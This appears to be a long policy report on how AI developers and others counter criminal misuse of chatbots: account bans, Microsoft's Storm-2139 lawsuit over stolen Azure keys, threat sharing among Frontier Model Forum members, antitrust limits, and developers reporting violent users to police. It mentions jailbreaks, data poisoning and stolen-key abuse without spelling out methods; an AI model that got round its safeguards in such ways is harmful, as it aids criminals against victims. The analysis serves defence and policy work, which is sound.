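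Outsiders have to take much more on trust. They can't read the prompts, so they can't judge how much Claude helped or whether the attackers could have managed without it. They also can't count the users a developer banned by mistake or the criminals it never noticed. Anthropic describes its published cases as the most notable rather than typical, so they are little help in estimating how common such misuse is.

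Anthropic says it stopped the influence network run from France early, before it built a real audience. Anthropic did act before many people were reading, but it did not act quickly. The network had already published at least 8,913 articles. Its sites posted nearly identical stories within three minutes of each other on 11 September 2025, and Anthropic's report covers only operations it disrupted from December onwards, so the network kept its access to Claude for at least eleven weeks after those posts.

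Developers have mixed motives for publishing. A frightening case makes a company look vigilant and its model look powerful, but admitting that the model helped a thief is embarrassing. In its report, Anthropic also accuses several Chinese competitors of copying Claude, so parts of the report serve the company's commercial interests.

Better measurement of the effects of account bans would help. When police seized booters, researchers could compare the number of attacks before and after. Bans leave no similar public record, and only the developer can easily tell whether a banned user has come back.

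### Suing Storm-2139

A lawsuit puts more evidence on the public record, though that evidence may still come from only one side. In late July 2024 Microsoft discovered that someone was using its customers' access keys to make prohibited images through Azure. The keys belonged to several companies, including some in Pennsylvania and New Jersey, and the images were charged to the companies' accounts.

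Microsoft's *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI* (2025) calls the network Storm-2139 and divides its members into three groups. Creators wrote the software, providers sold access to it, and users made images with it, including sexual images of celebrities who had not consented. Microsoft sued in December 2024, in the same Virginia federal court where it had sued over the Waledac botnet.

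| Step | Waledac (2010) | Storm-2139 (2024–2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Cut off the abuse | Microsoft needed a court order | Microsoft replaced the stolen keys itself, apparently by September 2024 |
| File in secret | Sealed complaint against 27 unknown people | Sealed complaint against 10 unknown people |
| Show an injury | Spam, break-ins and misuse of Microsoft's trademarks | Break-ins, stolen computing and images labelled with Microsoft's trademark |
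| Get a temporary order | VeriSign locked 277 domain names | Microsoft seized a website central to the scheme |
| Reveal the case | Microsoft served papers, sent emails and posted the documents online | The court unsealed the case in January 2025 |
| Identify defendants | Microsoft had only registration details, some probably false | Microsoft named four people in February 2025 |
| Seek a lasting remedy | Microsoft won the domain names by default | Microsoft asked for a permanent injunction, damages and the network's profits |

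Microsoft had replaced the stolen keys about three months before it sued over Storm-2139, so the court order was mainly useful against the business that sold access. Microsoft alleged that the scheme continued in some form until at least January 2025, and that one defendant had adapted the software to work with what appeared to be stolen Google keys.

Because the case involved stolen keys, Microsoft could again sue under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act for break-ins to its own computers. It also sued under a racketeering law that allows triple damages, and under copyright law, which forbids breaking certain access controls.

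The four named defendants appeared to live outside the United States, in Iran, Britain, Hong Kong and Vietnam. Microsoft argued that the Virginia court had jurisdiction over them partly because their websites depended on the .org and .net registries, which are both based in the state. It had also relied on the registries' location in its cases against botnets.

Botnet operators had usually ignored Microsoft's suits, but after the court unsealed this one, members of Storm-2139 speculated online about who the unnamed defendants were. Some posted the personal details of Microsoft's lawyers, and several suspected members emailed the lawyers to blame each other.

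Microsoft had also identified two people in the United States, but it withheld their names to avoid interfering with possible criminal investigations. It dropped its civil claims against one of them for a similar reason, and said it was preparing to refer people to the police in several countries. This was a sensible change, because security researchers had complained in 2012 that Microsoft's Zeus lawsuit disrupted criminal cases.

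Microsoft presents the quarrelling as evidence that the suit was a powerful deterrent. The suit probably frightened some members, but a count of stolen keys in use before and after it would be better evidence. Damages may also be difficult to collect, because a court can't easily make someone abroad pay. In *Microsoft Corporation v. Does 1-18* (2014), an earlier botnet case in the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Virginia, Microsoft won a default judgment and a permanent injunction against a named defendant, but a court can grant both without the defendant appearing.

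### Where action can hurt

Developers can ban an account quickly, but its user can usually replace it easily. The person behind the Bangladeshi fake news used 29 Claude accounts, and Anthropic expects further attempts. Larger operations use many more. Anthropic alleges that Moonshot, a Chinese AI developer, sent almost 300,000 requests through 5,380 fraudulent accounts in ten days, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons*. That is about 56 requests per account, so closing any one account would have made almost no difference.

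Cancelling a stolen key protects its owner and interrupts any attack the thief is running with it, but the thief may have other keys. Companies can reduce the supply of stolen keys by searching their own public code and apps for exposed ones before criminals do.

Resellers are a better target because one reseller may supply many criminals. In December 2023 Microsoft used a court order to seize websites that sold fraudulent Microsoft accounts. Sign-up traffic immediately fell by about 60 percent, close to the share of sign-ups that Microsoft or its partners later judged abusive. This is the clearest measured effect in any of these cases, but it concerns Microsoft accounts in general, and the fall may not have lasted.

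Some resellers also cheat their customers. A Russian- and Ukrainian-speaking group that Anthropic tracks sold cheap access to what it claimed was Claude, but sent the requests to a different model and stole the buyers' login details. Those buyers may be willing to give evidence against the sellers.

A reseller also has to collect money. Storm-2139's providers often charged different prices for different levels of service. If they used a payment company, it could have closed their accounts. Closing accounts would work less well against sellers who take cryptocurrency directly.

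Hosting companies can shut down the rented servers that criminals use to run their software or store stolen data. One ShinyHunters affiliate used ten servers rented from Amazon to search 1.8 million Android apps for exposed keys. The host may not notice anything unusual about such activity, while the AI developer may know what the servers are for. To act, the host therefore depends on the developer sending it the servers' addresses.

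Arresting people does the most lasting damage to an operation, but it depends on governments. Anthropic identified two members of a Chinese-speaking espionage group as undergraduates in Hunan province, and found that one was interviewing for an offensive hacking job at a Chinese security company. Few botnet investigators learned so much about a suspect. These findings won't lead to an arrest unless the Chinese police decide to act or the students travel abroad.

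### What a ban leaves behind

A consultant in Mali used Claude to build a surveillance system for the state's security services. The Next Web reports that the system monitored about 25 million SIM cards across the country's three mobile operators. Anthropic banned the account, but Claude had already done the programming, and the system kept working because it ran on other models on local computers.

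Others move between developers or use several at once. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) describes an influence operation, probably Russian, that came back after an earlier ban and used ChatGPT to write prompts apparently meant for other companies' video models. OpenAI could remove the new accounts but not the finished videos. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) notes that attackers may use different models at different stages. Each developer then sees only part of the activity, which might look harmless by itself.

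Open-weight models set a firmer limit on what account bans can achieve. CyberScoop reports that a Chinese influence operation had only one known ChatGPT account, but it also had hundreds of staff, thousands of fake social media accounts and Chinese models that it ran locally. Jacob Klein, head of Anthropic's threat intelligence team, said in Axios' *Governments are turning to Claude to automate spying* that some users had switched to open models after Anthropic's safeguards and bans caused them too much trouble.

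The takedowns of the previous fifteen years mostly targeted something the criminals had to keep using, such as a domain name or a server. A downloaded model can run without contacting its developer again. The developer can stop offering the file but can't delete existing copies, and a court order against the developer wouldn't remove them either.

Some other ways to disrupt misuse still work. Large models need expensive hardware, so many criminals will rent it, and the rental company can close their accounts. But that company normally sees how much computing a customer uses but not what the customer asks the model to do, so it would need a tip from a victim, a security firm or the police. Defenders can also go after resellers, stolen data and the people involved.

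Switching to another model is a setback for the criminal, who presumably chose Claude or ChatGPT because it was better or more convenient. Nobody outside the developers can say how large the setback is, and it will shrink as open-weight models improve. The right time for a ban depends on how immediate the harm is. If a thief is copying a retailer's database, the developer should cut off access at once. If the user is still building tools and nobody is in immediate danger, a few more days of investigation could reveal the servers, other accounts and intended victims before the developer loses track of the user.

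## 2025–2026: threat sharing between rival AI developers

When one AI developer bans a criminal, its rivals don't automatically find out. Since March 2025, six large American companies have had a formal agreement to share some of what they learn. They share it through the Frontier Model Forum, the industry body they support.

### The agreement of March 2025

The members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Their experts and lawyers spent about a year deciding what they could safely exchange. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* describes a voluntary scheme, restricted to members, with three categories:

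- Vulnerabilities are flaws in a model or its safeguards. They include jailbreaks, which are prompts that get round the safeguards, and data poisoning, in which an attacker corrupts what a model learns from.
- Threats are attempts to gain unauthorised access to a model or to manipulate it. Members can share who is doing this and how, along with indicators such as network addresses.
- Capabilities of concern are things a model can do that could cause large-scale harm, such as helping to develop a biological weapon or attack a computer network.

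A company that receives information may use it only for nine safety or security purposes, which the Frontier Model Forum published in May 2026. These include improving detection, testing models and fixing the company's own weaknesses. Google, for example, may not use a report about a flaw in an OpenAI model to win OpenAI's customers. The limits protect the sender's secrets and make it harder to argue that the exchange is a cover for collusion.

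The Forum says its legal and technical systems keep exchanges confidential and comply with antitrust law, but it has said little about how those systems work. In a review of safety practices, the Future of Life Institute (2025), a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, called the details of the agreement's implementation and use "unclear".

### What the members have exchanged

The Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update*, published in February 2026, reports that members had shared information in all three categories, including collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols. They had also used the shared information to write guidance and build test data for "dual-use" prompts, which are questions about biology or hacking that could come from a legitimate researcher or an attacker.

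The update gives no figures, so readers can't tell whether one company supplied nearly all the reports or whether a warning took two months to arrive. Keeping the jailbreaks secret is sensible, but publishing the number of reports and the typical delay would not help attackers. Government auditors discovered how heavily Automated Indicator Sharing depended on one agency because they could count the indicators.

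In November 2026 the Forum proposed a common severity rating for jailbreaks, modelled on the one security teams use for software flaws. It grades a jailbreak by how much capability an attacker gains, how widely it works and how easy it is to use (Ferreira, 2026, *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*). A shared scale would help recipients decide what to fix first. It may also make better statistics possible, because the Forum could publish the number of severe jailbreaks its members had exchanged without describing any of them.

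### Does a fraudster count as a threat?

The announcement defines threats as those "directed to the unauthorized access or manipulation of frontier AI models", so the target must be the model. On a plain reading, this excludes fraud in which a customer with an ordinary account, paid for with their own card, asks a model to write invoices that seem to come from a company's usual supplier. The model works as designed, and the victim is the company that pays the invoices.

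The agreement's purpose is limited to managing risks to national security and public safety, such as weapons of mass destruction and advanced hacking, and invoice fraud is neither of these. A lawyer could still try to stretch the wording to cover it. If the customer deceived the model by pretending to be training staff to spot fake invoices, that might count as manipulation. The developer could also argue that its terms of service forbid fraud, so the customer's access was unauthorised.

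One of the nine permitted uses mentions detecting "potential misuse", but it governs how a company uses information it has already received and does not expand what other companies may send.

The criminal who stole keys from an AI vendor and then attacked about thirty AI companies clearly fits the definition. The ShinyHunters affiliates also fit when they used stolen keys. An affiliate with a paid account is harder to classify, though hacking ability is a capability of concern and any jailbreak they used would be a vulnerability. The paid influence network run from France doesn't fit any part of the definition, but Anthropic still told industry partners about it. Developers can evidently warn each other outside the agreement, but then they have to settle the legal questions themselves.

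The Forum defends its narrow scope by saying that it brings together the specialists who work on a particular risk and spares them irrelevant reports. This is a good reason to keep reports of invoice fraud away from a team that works on biological weapons, but it doesn't justify having no channel for fraud, especially since fraudsters probably far outnumber weapon designers and can easily switch models.

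### How it differs from an ISAC

| | Frontier Model Forum agreement | Industry sharing centre (ISAC) |
|---|---|---|
| Membership | Six large developers | Usually open to firms across a sector, often for a fee |
| Staffing | Members' own specialists exchange material through the Forum's systems | Centre compiles and prioritises reports for members |
| Anonymity | Confidential; the Forum has announced no anonymous channel | FS-ISAC let banks report without giving their names |
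| Government access | None through the agreement so far; members have their own contacts with officials | Varies; FS-ISAC at first kept its reports from the government |
| Published results | General descriptions, no counts | Mostly confidential, though auditors have examined some centres |

Anonymous reporting would offer little protection in a group of six, because each recipient would know that a report came from one of the other five companies, and the details would often reveal which model it concerned. A bank can stay anonymous much more easily in a group of thousands. But six companies that meet regularly can notice when one stops contributing, even though the Forum has announced no minimum contribution like the Cyber Threat Alliance's.

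The Frontier Model Forum has also told the government's standards institute that it has no part in mandatory incident reporting. That keeps candid exchanges away from regulators. But if the intended victim is a hospital or a bank, a warning could stay inside the group, as FS-ISAC's did in 2000.

### Companies outside the group

Neither Elon Musk's AI company, SpaceXAI, nor any startup or smaller developer belongs to the Forum, according to Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration*. A criminal banned by all six members can therefore go to a developer that has received no warning and may have only a few people working on misuse. In February 2026 the Forum announced plans for a pilot with non-members, beginning with other leading developers. In May it still described expansion as work in progress.

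Chinese developers are also outside the Forum. They would benefit as much as anyone from warnings about stolen keys or people trying to make weapons, and Chinese authorities have cooperated before, when they helped block Conficker's domain names. But Forum members accuse some of these companies of copying their models, so those companies would both receive warnings and be the subject of them. Many Chinese developers' models are also open-weight, so someone misusing one may have no account to warn about.

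### Working together against copying

Companies often use distillation legitimately, to train one of their own models on the answers of another of their models. American developers object when a rival secretly distills their models on a large scale. Anthropic alleges that Moonshot did this to its models using thousands of fraudulent accounts.

Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (6 April 2026) reported that the three companies had begun sharing information through the Forum to detect distillation that broke their terms of service. They could usefully compare suspicious accounts, network addresses, behaviour patterns and hashed prompts. A hash is a short code calculated from a text. If two companies find the same hash, they know that both received the same prompt, and neither has to show the other its customers' messages. Changing one word produces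 a different hash, so this method can catch copying software that sends the same prompts repeatedly, but not someone who rewrites each request.

Bloomberg reported the sharing less than two months after Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had all described distillation campaigns in February. This speed supports the view that companies share fastest when their own business is at stake. Copying hurts a developer directly, since a cheaper model with similar abilities can take its customers, while fraud mostly harms others. In the sharing game, a rival might gain less from a warning about a fraudster than the sender lost by sending it, and then both companies would lose by sharing even if both kept their promises.

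But the agreement, systems and lawyers had already been in place for a year by April, which explains much of the speed. Members had first used the agreement for jailbreaks and biological risks, where the commercial gain is less obvious. There is also a public reason to worry about distillation. Chris Meserole, who runs the Forum, told a House subcommittee that copying transfers a model's abilities without its safeguards, and that criminals can then freely use openly released copies (*Testimony of Chris Meserole*, 2026).

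Even with a commercial interest in cooperating, the companies did so only to a limited extent. Just Security quotes Meserole as saying that, because of antitrust law, members had been cautious even about discussing how to identify distillation and had not discussed how to counter it. The evidence therefore fits a modest version of the claim, that self-interest probably helped to get distillation onto the agenda sooner than fraud. One case can't show much more, particularly when outsiders learned of it from unnamed sources and don't know when the Forum's other exchanges took place.

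### Sharing warnings and agreeing to slow down

American courts automatically condemn some agreements between competitors, such as those to fix prices or limit output. They judge most others under the "rule of reason", which weighs the harm to competition against the benefits.

If Anthropic gives OpenAI a spy's network addresses, OpenAI can check its own records and decide for itself whether to ban anyone, and ordinary customers lose nothing. The antitrust agencies said in 2014 that exchanging this kind of technical information was unlikely to cause concern. But if the two companies agreed to delay their next models by three months, every customer would wait longer than they would have under competition. A judge could see that as a limit on output, whatever the motive.

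Some useful cooperation falls between these two. If all six members agreed to refuse service to a reseller that supplies criminals, the reseller could call that a boycott, which can also break antitrust law. Sharing the evidence and letting each member decide separately would be safer, but the reseller could then keep buying from whichever company decided last.

A more contentious kind of agreement came to court in September 2026. On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay urging the industry to slow development for safety, and the heads of OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google DeepMind publicly agreed. Six days later, four people who pay for chatbots sued the companies in a federal court in California. They argue that the companies illegally agreed to make subscriptions worth less than they would have been under competition (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic,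 OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). They don't object to a company slowing down on its own.

The suit is about the pace of development, so a win for the subscribers would not make it illegal to exchange indicators, but it may make lawyers more nervous about any meeting between the companies. Members of the Forum would be wise to keep talk of release dates out of its threat-sharing channel, because a plaintiff would search the records for it.

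### A waiver for both, or for one?

Amodei had asked the government for a "narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". OpenAI's Sam Altman replied that the companies need not wait for an exemption to begin. The request met opposition in Washington, where Senator Josh Hawley said there was "no world" in which he would agree to an exemption. Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield* reported that FTC chair Andrew Ferguson doubted the sincerity of companies that wanted both more regulation and permission to agree on limits. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reported that the Trump administration dismissed the companies' approach in October as "moat-digging", or protecting themselves from competitors.

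The U.S. Senate's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026), a bill that Senators Adam Schiff and Jim Banks introduced in July, covers both kinds of cooperation but treats them differently. Companies could exchange information or assistance on listed AI security risks without breaking antitrust law. They could also agree to delay or limit a model, but only after giving the Justice Department written notice of the risk and the planned restriction. In either case, a company that was sued would have to prove it had acted in good faith and exclusively for security. The protection for exchanging information would not extend to price-fixing or boycotts.

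The bill's list of risks includes weapons, serious disruption of infrastructure, models that escape human control, and distillation by China and three other countries. Like the Forum, it leaves out ordinary fraud. A stolen key would count only if it created a substantial risk of one of the other listed harms or served one of those four countries. If Congress passed the bill unchanged, it would give firmer protection to much of what the Forum already covers.

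Just Security's article argues that the companies need a law because guidance from the agencies would not stop private plaintiffs from suing. Its authors are not neutral, since they work with the Law Reform Institute, which advised the bill's sponsors, but the subscribers' suit illustrates their point. The companies nearly got a narrow exemption. Gold (2026), in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*, reported that senators had at one stage secured one in the annual defence bill.

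In November the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) asked a group of antitrust experts, whom the business lobby did not name, whether rivals who agree to slow or coordinate new AI capabilities need special protection. Of the seven answers it quoted, six rejected an exemption, and four of those six favoured guidance or suggested it might help. One expert warned that industries have often used safety as an excuse for standards that limit competition. Another cited a 1978 Supreme Court case in which an engineers' professional society defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that cheap bids would lead to unsafe buildings. The Court rejected this defence.

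Those answers concern slowing down, which is the harder case. Guidance looks more useful for exchanging indicators. Several experts suggested a business review letter, in which the Justice Department tells a company whether it intends to challenge a plan. Just Security objects that these letters often take months, too long when researchers find an urgent flaw. But the Forum could ask once about its categories and rules, rather than for each warning, add fraud and influence operations to the request, and then share quickly within what the department cleared. The letter would not bind private plaintiffs, but it would weaken their case.

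Asking for permission to share warnings and permission to slow down in the same bill seems a mistake. Few of the critics have objected to sharing warnings, but that permission may now fail because of opposition to slowing down.

### A new centre or the existing ones

In July 2025 the Trump administration's AI Action Plan proposed an ISAC for AI (AI-ISAC). The Department of Homeland Security would set it up with two other federal offices to share information about AI security threats across critical infrastructure. Cybersecurity Dive points out that it would be the first ISAC for a technology instead of an industry. The AI-ISAC could include developers outside the Forum and let them share threat information with the banks, hospitals and power companies that criminals attack.

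The ISAC for information technology companies thinks this unnecessary. IT-ISAC's *Leverage Existing ISACs to Share AI Threat Information* argues that AI is one of many tools attackers use, and that nobody has built a separate centre for phishing or malware. Existing centres already discuss AI threats, exchange reports with each other and know their own industries. If the government has information about such threats, it can send it to them today. The IT-ISAC would face a new competitor for members and attention, but Meserole, who has no ISAC to protect, also told Congress that strengthening existing channels would be faster than creating new ones. (The Forum is, of course, one of the existing channels.)

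The IT-ISAC is right about what happens after a developer sends a warning. A hospital can block a criminal's server without knowing that a model wrote the attack code, and it will probably act faster on a warning from a centre it already trusts. The argument is weaker for the work done before the warning is sent. Few ISAC members have ever handled prompts and account details as evidence, and someone has to turn these into a warning that a hospital can use without exposing customers' conversations. A small team could do that for all the existing centres without recruiting its own members.

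The government has been slow to choose among its options for an AI information-sharing centre. In February 2026 Nick Andersen, a senior official at CISA, said that a memo with several options was still circulating among departments and that there was no timetable. Nextgov's *AI info-sharing center is in development, CISA official says* also reports that he wanted to avoid duplicating the work of private groups. CISA has apparently announced nothing more about the centre.

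AI's legal status complicates the choice because AI is not one of the 16 sectors the government lists as critical infrastructure. In August, the nonprofit Americans for Responsible Innovation proposed adding AI to the list and putting CISA in charge of the sector. *The push to designate AI as the next critical infrastructure sector* (Johnson, 2026) cites a former homeland security official who said that any attempt to name a lead agency would start a turf war.

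In October President Trump announced a task force to coordinate the government's dealings with AI companies and infrastructure operators. CISA would be the obvious agency to run an AI-ISAC, but Geller's *As the White House touts its AI task force* (2026) reported in November that the agency was still absent from the public plans. The task force has since discussed how to encourage banks, energy companies and emergency services to report AI-powered attacks, according to EconoTimes' *AI Task Force Weighs Reporting* (2026). Those operators already have ISACs, so the task force could begin by asking what these centres are missing.

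## 2025–2026: when an AI developer tells the police about a user

A warning to a rival developer may stop a banned user from opening an account elsewhere, but it does nothing about a user who is planning to shoot people. A developer that suspects such a plan can refer the user to the police. In Canada, that decision was OpenAI's alone. Companies there "decide for themselves whether to report", according to CIPPIC, a technology law clinic at the University of Ottawa.

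### Tumbler Ridge

In June 2025 OpenAI's automated system flagged a ChatGPT account for possible violence, and employees reviewed it. Some thought the messages pointed to real violence and urged the company to alert Canadian police, according to CIPPIC. OpenAI banned the account but did not alert the police.

On 10 February 2026 the account's owner, an 18-year-old, carried out a mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. The attack killed eight people, including five children aged 11 to 13, and wounded 27, according to the B.C. government (2026). The attacker then committed suicide. OpenAI contacted the police only after the shooting, as the Vancouver Sun's *RCMP confirm police were contacted about Tumbler Ridge shooter’s ChatGPT* (2026) reports.

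Ann O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, explained the decision in a letter to Canada's AI minister on 26 February. In June 2025 the company's reviewers had not found "credible and imminent planning", then the test for a referral. The newer test is "more flexible" and allows for users who never discuss "the target, means, and timing of planned violence" but may still pose a "potential risk of imminent violence". O'Leary wrote that OpenAI would refer the same account if discovered today.

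The old test required signs of a plan, while the new one lets reviewers act on signs that a person is dangerous. Both contain the word "imminent", but the shooting came about eight months after the ban, so reviewers would have had to read that word very loosely to refer this user in June. That decision is easier to be sure of now that the shooting has happened.

OpenAI had apparently relaxed its test before the shooting, since O'Leary dated the work on the new criteria to "several months ago". But OpenAI had already closed the account by then. The new test could have helped only if OpenAI had reviewed the accounts it had banned for violence under the old one, and O'Leary mentioned no such review. Any developer that lowers its threshold would be wise to review its earlier bans.

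The ban didn't keep the user off ChatGPT either. After the attacker's name became public, OpenAI found a second account and shared it with the police. The company promised to get better at spotting banned users who return and to set up direct contacts with Canadian police. Canada's justice minister warned that regulation could follow if OpenAI did not act quickly, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI promises Canada tighter safety protocols*.

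In September 2026, British Columbia sued OpenAI in California. The province's attorney general said the company had refused to share the shooter's chat history with the province (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter’s chat history*). Without the messages, outsiders can't judge whether the reviewers made a reasonable mistake. Nobody can know whether a referral would have prevented the attack.

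### Three referrals by Anthropic

Later in 2026, Anthropic reported at least three users for threats of violence. *Claude Can't Report You, but Someone at Anthropic Can* (Brinsa, 2026) gives the times of the first two cases. *‘You are never truly anonymous’* (Constantin, 2026) describes the Florida arrest, and *Police raid South Korean man's home over threat to Claude AI chatbot* (New Vision, 2026) covers the third case.

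| Place | What the user allegedly told Claude | Timing | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| San Francisco, August | He had bought a rifle and had Anthropic's chief executive "in his sights" | Messages on a Friday afternoon; Anthropic told police the next Tuesday at 9 a.m. | No arrest or charge by 4 September |
| Lee County, Florida, September | She would "shoot up" the sheriff's office; a day later, she had a new gun | Felony charge four days after the first message | Arrest at home |
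| Namyangju, South Korea, November | He would blow up Anthropic's headquarters | Police at his home eight days later | No explosives found |

The two men said they had been joking or venting. The woman said she used AI like a "diary".

The San Francisco case drew the most criticism. Anthropic told officers that the man meant to kill its employees but refused to show them what he had written, citing its own policy. The journalist Daniel Boguslaw argued in The American Prospect that Anthropic had reported a user for speech and then withheld the evidence. He called this "pre-crime" policing. Anthropic said its safeguards had worked as intended.

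Anthropic was right to call the police about a man who said he had bought a rifle and named a target. Boguslaw's objection to withholding the messages is much stronger than the case against making the report. The officers needed the surrounding messages to judge whether the threat was a joke, and they had only the company's summary. The delay is also a problem. If Anthropic's reviewers saw the messages on Friday and thought the danger urgent, they waited more than three days to call, and if they saw them only on Tuesday, the detection system was slow.

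In November Anthropic gave the FBI both the South Korean user's messages and his account information, according to Radar Digital's *Threat made to Claude mobilizes FBI and South Korean police* (2026). It is unclear whether the company had changed its policy or considered a bomb threat more urgent.

Anthropic also had a conflict of interest in two of the three cases, because it was judging threats against itself. Boguslaw reports that Anthropic's security staff follow protests and track "persons of interest". His examples mostly concern the safety of executives and offices. They don't show that Anthropic searches Claude conversations for critics, though users can't check whether it does. Brinsa complains that Anthropic's policies explain what the company may do, but not who decides, how fast or at what threshold.

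### What American law allows

The Stored Communications Act of 1986 restricts when companies that carry or store the public's messages may disclose them. Four of its exceptions matter here:

- Emergencies. A company may give messages to a government body if it believes in good faith that a danger of death or serious physical injury requires disclosure without delay. The messages must relate to the emergency.
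- Protecting the provider. A company may disclose messages where this is necessary to protect its own rights or property.
- Accidental discovery. A company may give the police messages that it came across inadvertently and that appear to concern a crime. A developer that scans every conversation for threats will struggle to call a discovery accidental.
- Consent. A company may disclose messages if the sender or the intended recipient agrees.

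The Act defines government bodies as American federal, state or local ones, so the emergency exception doesn't cover sending a conversation directly to police in Canada or South Korea. Going through the FBI, as Anthropic did, avoids this problem. OpenAI, which has contacted Canadian police directly, may need a different legal basis to give them messages.

Account details, such as a user's name or network address, follow different rules. Under the Act, a company needs an exception to give them to an American government body but can give them to anyone else. A developer can therefore identify a customer to a rival company more easily than to the FBI.

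It is unclear whether the Act applies to chatbots. Congress wrote it for services that carry messages between people and for companies that store or process customers' data. Someone who types into ChatGPT is writing to OpenAI's computers. If that makes OpenAI the recipient, it can consent to disclosure, much as a person who receives a letter may show it to the police. The Act also protects stored data only if the company has no right to look at it for purposes other than storing or processing it, and developers commonly reserve the right to review conversations or train on them. But a saved chat history closely resembles stored data, and users expect it to stay private. Until the courts settle the question, a cautious developer will assume the Act applies.

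A developer's own policy may allow more disclosure than the exceptions do. Anthropic's allows disclosure to "prevent serious harm to any person or to property", according to Constantin, but the emergency exception covers only death and serious injury. To report a planned arson of an empty warehouse, Anthropic might have to argue that users had consented to disclosure by accepting its policy.

### When a company searches for the state

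The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution limits searches by the government. If a company searches on behalf of the police, a court can treat it as the government's agent and exclude evidence it found without a warrant. AI developers run this risk, as do the companies that work beside FBI agents at the NCFTA in Pittsburgh. Judges generally ask whether officials knew of the search and encouraged or accepted it, and whether the company meant to help the police or to serve its own purposes.

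*United States v. Ackerman*, which a federal appeals court decided in 2016, shows how the handling of a company's report can create legal problems for a prosecution. AOL's software recognised one of four images attached to an email as known child abuse material. AOL forwarded the email, unopened, to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, a nonprofit that receives such reports under federal law, where an analyst opened the email and all four attachments. Neil Gorsuch, now a Supreme Court justice, wrote that the centre was a governmental entity, or at least the government's agent, and that its analyst had searched further than AOL had. A later ruling let the prosecution keep its evidence because it found that the investigators had acted in good faith.

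For AI developers, this suggests that an employee should read the worrying messages before anyone refers them to the police, and that the police should get only those messages. An officer who then wants the user's other conversations, which no employee has opened, should get a warrant. This is a good reason for a developer to withhold a user's full history, but not the few messages that led to the referral.

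The doctrine also affects how legislators should write a reporting law. A duty to report what staff have already found is fairly safe, and American law has long imposed one for child abuse material without ordering companies to look for it. A duty to scan every conversation for signs of violence would make it much easier for a defendant to argue that the developer was searching on the government's behalf. So would an informal arrangement in which the FBI gives a developer a list of names to watch.

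### The European rules

EU data protection law (the GDPR) requires a legal ground for passing on personal data. A developer can rely on its "legitimate interests" if the user's rights don't outweigh them. Under the law's preamble, reporting a possible crime to the authorities in an individual case counts as a legitimate interest. Routinely sending the police unusual conversations would be much harder to justify. Conversations about health, religion or politics get extra protection. Sending a European user's data to the FBI also requires a further legal ground for the transfer abroad.

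In some cases EU law requires a referral rather than just permitting it. Under Article 18 of the Digital Services Act, a hosting company that becomes aware of information that raises suspicion of a crime threatening someone's life or safety must promptly inform the police or judicial authorities of the member state concerned. The duty covers crimes that may already have happened and those "likely to take place". If the company can't tell which country is concerned, it can report to the authorities where it is established or has its legal representative, or to Europol.

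It is unclear whether a chatbot is a hosting service, because it stores what users type but also writes the replies, which an ordinary host doesn't do. If Article 18 applies, its threshold is lower than either of OpenAI's tests, because suspicion is enough and the danger need not be imminent. Employees' concern about the Tumbler Ridge account might have triggered the duty if the user had lived in France. The same law forbids governments from imposing a general duty to monitor, so a developer that never looks at its users' conversations has little to report.

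### A server, a pathogen and a threat

Suppose a developer bans the criminal who robbed the retailer and in the conversation finds the address of the server that received the stolen data. Nobody's life is in danger, so the emergency exception doesn't apply. The developer's own property is at stake if the criminal used a stolen key, but perhaps not if he paid for his account.

The 2015 Act on sharing threat information does apply. The address is an indicator, and the Act permits sharing it despite other laws, which removes most of the doubt about the Stored Communications Act. However, a company that shares it with the federal government generally has to use the Department of Homeland Security's channel to be protected from lawsuits, and an email to an FBI agent may not qualify. In Europe the address may count as personal data, but network security is a legitimate interest under the GDPR's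 preamble. Article 18 doesn't apply to an ordinary data theft. The developer can send the address the same day and leave out the rest of the conversation.

A conversation that suggests work on a pathogen is a much harder case. A user might spend three weeks asking how a virus could spread more easily, then ask how to avoid a supplier's safety checks. The 2015 Act would not protect a developer that shared this conversation, because the threat is to people and not computers. If the user got past the model's safeguards with a jailbreak, the Act would probably cover sharing the jailbreak as an indicator, but not the developer's suspicions about the biology.

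The remaining option is the emergency exception, which requires a danger that can't wait. The possible harm is enormous, but the user may be months from being able to cause it. A developer needs only a good-faith belief that the exception applies, so it could defend a report, though less easily than one about a bomb threat. Article 18 doesn't require urgency, so European law might require a referral in this case that American law only arguably permits.

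The user may also be a vaccine researcher, and a mistaken referral could end their career, whereas a mistaken ban would only delay their work. A biologist should therefore read the conversation before anyone calls the police, and the developer could ask government specialists about the science in general terms without identifying the user.

In the third case, a user names a former partner, gives her address and writes that he will go there on Friday with a knife. The 2015 Act again gives no protection, but the developer has little need for it. The emergency exception applies, the GDPR allows disclosure to protect someone's life, and Article 18 would probably require disclosure if the developer is a host. The developer should immediately send the police the threatening messages, enough of the surrounding conversation to judge them, and the account details.

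### Missed warnings and needless visits

Most cases are less clear than that of the man with the knife, and with so many users, mistakes in either direction are dangerous. Suppose that 100 million people use a chatbot, and that 100 of them reveal signs of serious violence they will later commit. Software flags 90 of them, but it also flags one in every thousand other users, or about 100,000 people. Employees review every flag, refer 90 percent of the flagged users who are dangerous and dismiss 99 percent of those who are harmless.

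The police would receive 81 reports about dangerous people and 1,000 about harmless ones. If the developer lowered its threshold so that reviewers referred 95 percent of the dangerous users but dismissed only 95 percent of the harmless ones, those numbers would rise to about 86 and 5,000. For each additional dangerous person reported, the police would receive nearly 900 more reports about harmless people.

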